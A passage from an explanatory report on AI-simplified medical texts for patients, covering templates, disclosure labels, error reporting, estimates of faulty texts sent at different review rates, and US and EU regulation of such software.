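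A hospital can use templates instead of the model to word the most dangerous details. Software can copy drug names, doses and dates directly from the record and list stopped drugs under their own heading, so that an instruction such as "stop atenolol" can't be lost. Set phrases can express uncertainty, as in Cochrane's scale from "reduces" to "may reduce". A fixed rule could also add the crisis line number that the agents in PatientAgentBench left out. These measures seem a sensible precaution for discharge instructions, although the discharge studies described earlier did not test them. Templates protect only the details that someone thought to include, and they will also copy any wrong dose in the record.

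### Labels and error reports

Ochsner Health, a health system in Louisiana, adds a footer to AI-drafted messages. According to the AMA's *Never terse, always on*, the footer states that software generated part of the message and that the patient's clinician edited and approved it. Since January 2025, California has required AI-generated clinical messages to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, but it exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

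Labels disclosing the use of AI inform patients but don't catch errors. They don't seem to deter many patients. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, 1,455 people were only slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had helped to write it. A general warning, such as Sutter Health's that the tool "can sometimes make mistakes", doesn't identify which sentences may be wrong. It would be more useful to state whether a clinician has checked that particular text against the patient's record.

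Error reports can reveal faults that testing missed, but only if someone notices the faults. Sutter Health's patients can rate Emmie's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A patient can report a confusing answer this way, but is unlikely to report a lost "may" or a missing side effect. Hospitals would learn more if clinicians checked a random sample of answers against the record. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) found that only 9 of 78 studies described any monitoring after deployment, while 44 specified human oversight. Most of the 78 studies tested models outside everyday care, so there was not yet a deployed system to monitor.

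### How many faulty texts get through

A small error rate produces many faulty texts when a service is large. Suppose that a health system drafts 55,000 explanations, the number of messages in Memorial Hermann's announcement, and that 7.2% contain an error, the pooled rate for simplified radiology reports in Alabed and colleagues' meta-analysis. Then:

faulty texts sent = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

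Without review, patients would receive 55,000 × 0.072 = 3,960 faulty texts. If reviewers caught half of these, 1,980 would still reach patients. The table also uses the meta-analysis's 0.9% rate for clinically significant errors.

| Share of faulty texts that reviewers catch | Texts sent with any error | Texts sent with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| None (no review) | 3,960 | 495 |
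| 20% | 3,168 | 396 |
| 50% | 1,980 | 248 |
| 88% | 475 | 59 |

The 20% and 88% catch rates come from other tasks. The first is close to the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists after a wrong suggestion, and the second comes from speech recognition. The 50% rate is assumed, and lies between them. Memorial Hermann's real figures could be better or worse than any of these. Newer models probably make fewer errors than those in the meta-analysis, but lab results and pathology reports may be harder to explain than radiology reports.

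The number of errors left after review depends as much on the quality of the review as on the model. Raising the share of errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 88% cuts the remaining errors by about three-quarters, as would switching to a model that makes a quarter as many errors.

### When the software is a medical device

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, exempt software must, among other conditions, support a healthcare provider and let the provider independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three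 weeks earlier.

The Cures Act's exemption for decision support does not cover software that advises patients. The CITI Program, a training organisation, calls decision support for patients and caregivers "generally device territory". Another part of the Act exempts software that displays lab results with general background information, unless its maker intends it to interpret them. A portal that displays a general description of potassium beside a result would therefore be exempt, but one that interprets a patient's own high potassium is much closer to being a device.

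Companies choose their words carefully because intended use matters. Sutter Health states on its page that Emmie "is not intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", and the rest of that sentence closely follows the legal definition of a device. Such a disclaimer helps the company but doesn't settle whether the product is a device, since the FDA can also consider how a company promotes the product and what the product does in practice.

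In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper, which is not a binding rule, bases risk on how strongly the software directs the user towards an action and on what happens if the user relies on a wrong output, according to the law firm Covington (2026). By that reasoning, a list of which tablets to take carries much more risk than a definition of whiplash, even if the same model writes both.

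In EU law, too, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the maker's intended purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that only stores or transmits records is not a device. Medical software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The regulation probably does not cover a tool that rewords general leaflets, but it may well cover one that interprets a patient's own scan report.

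### The EU AI Act

A medical device that uses AI and needs an independent assessment counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The maker must also state how accurate the system is, which could be very useful for medical text simplification because hospitals and outside researchers could test the declared figure.

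An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

Some transparency duties started earlier, on 2 August 2026. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A hospital whose staff check its AI-written leaflets could therefore publish them without a label. The transparency rules do not limit how many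 errors a text may contain.

### Rules for authors and publishers

Medical journals mostly regulate AI through disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many leading journals follow, does not allow an AI tool to be listed as an author. Authors must disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for the result. The committee warns that AI output can sound authoritative while being wrong or incomplete. The JAMA journals also ask for the tool's name and version and the dates of use.

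Cochrane and three other organisations that produce evidence reviews issued a joint position on AI in 2025. Under it, authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement. A model writing a plain language summary makes such a judgement when it chooses between "reduces" and "probably reduces".

These rules make a named person responsible for the summary, whereas a chatbot's summary has no such person. But they do not specify how thoroughly the named person should check the summary against the review. They also apply only to what the publisher issues. A platform that rewrites a Cochrane summary for its own users is not an author, so it does not have to disclose anything to the journal.

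Research registries fall outside editors' rules as well. ResearchMatch, a US registry that connects volunteers with researchers, is an early documented case of machine-drafted summaries. A change of meaning in these summaries may affect a reader's decision about whether to join a study. US ethics boards normally review recruitment material, which gives a second person the chance to catch an error.

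### Whether a flawed plain version is better than none

Opponents of early deployment can argue that patients who find a text confusing know they haven't understood it, and may call the clinic or ask a pharmacist. If they read a fluent version with a mistake in it, they have no reason to ask. TechTarget cites early data that 42% of people who use a health chatbot do not follow up with a doctor, though many of them may not have needed to.

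Supporters reply that patients are already getting unchecked explanations. KFF Health News describes a 76-year-old woman in Milwaukee who wrote to her doctor about two abnormal values in her results. While she waited for an answer, she put the results into Claude, and its response reassured her. OpenAI estimates that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question each week. If hospitals offer nothing, many of their patients will use a general chatbot that can't see their records.

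That alternative carries risks. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries and found that between 51.6% and 61.7% of users received at least one high-risk response. Questions about symptoms and care drew high-risk responses 33% to 48% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. The rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, possibly because people asked newer models harder questions. Users were mostly asking for advice, so these figures can't be used to estimate the error rate of simplified reports.

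The study also supports the idea that an assistant with access to the patient's chart could avoid some mistakes. When the evaluators took into account what users had revealed earlier, the share of high-risk responses rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. An answer that is harmless for most people can be dangerous for someone with asthma or kidney disease. Epic's director told TechTarget that access to the chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, but the article gives no figures to support him.

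An executive at Reid Health, the second US health system to launch Emmie, says that free chatbots can sound certain when they are incomplete or wrong. The same is true of a portal assistant, and patients may trust a wrong answer more if it comes from their own hospital. The chief executive of K Health, which provides AI-assisted care, told the Miami Herald that doctors make mistakes too, and that going without good information because of long waits could be "way worse".

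Unreviewed simplifications may be worthwhile for patients who would otherwise get no help at all. Kumar and colleagues found that a good plain version of a discharge summary can greatly improve understanding, but their study did not show how often unreviewed versions are good. The argument for a clinician-approved draft is therefore much stronger than for an unreviewed answer, as long as the clinician actually compares the draft with the record.

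The dispute over unreviewed assistants depends on what patients would do without them. A trial could settle much of it by giving patients their own results with a portal assistant, a general chatbot or neither, then checking what they believed and what they did next. Hospitals that already offer Emmie could run such a trial because they have the records, patients and software.
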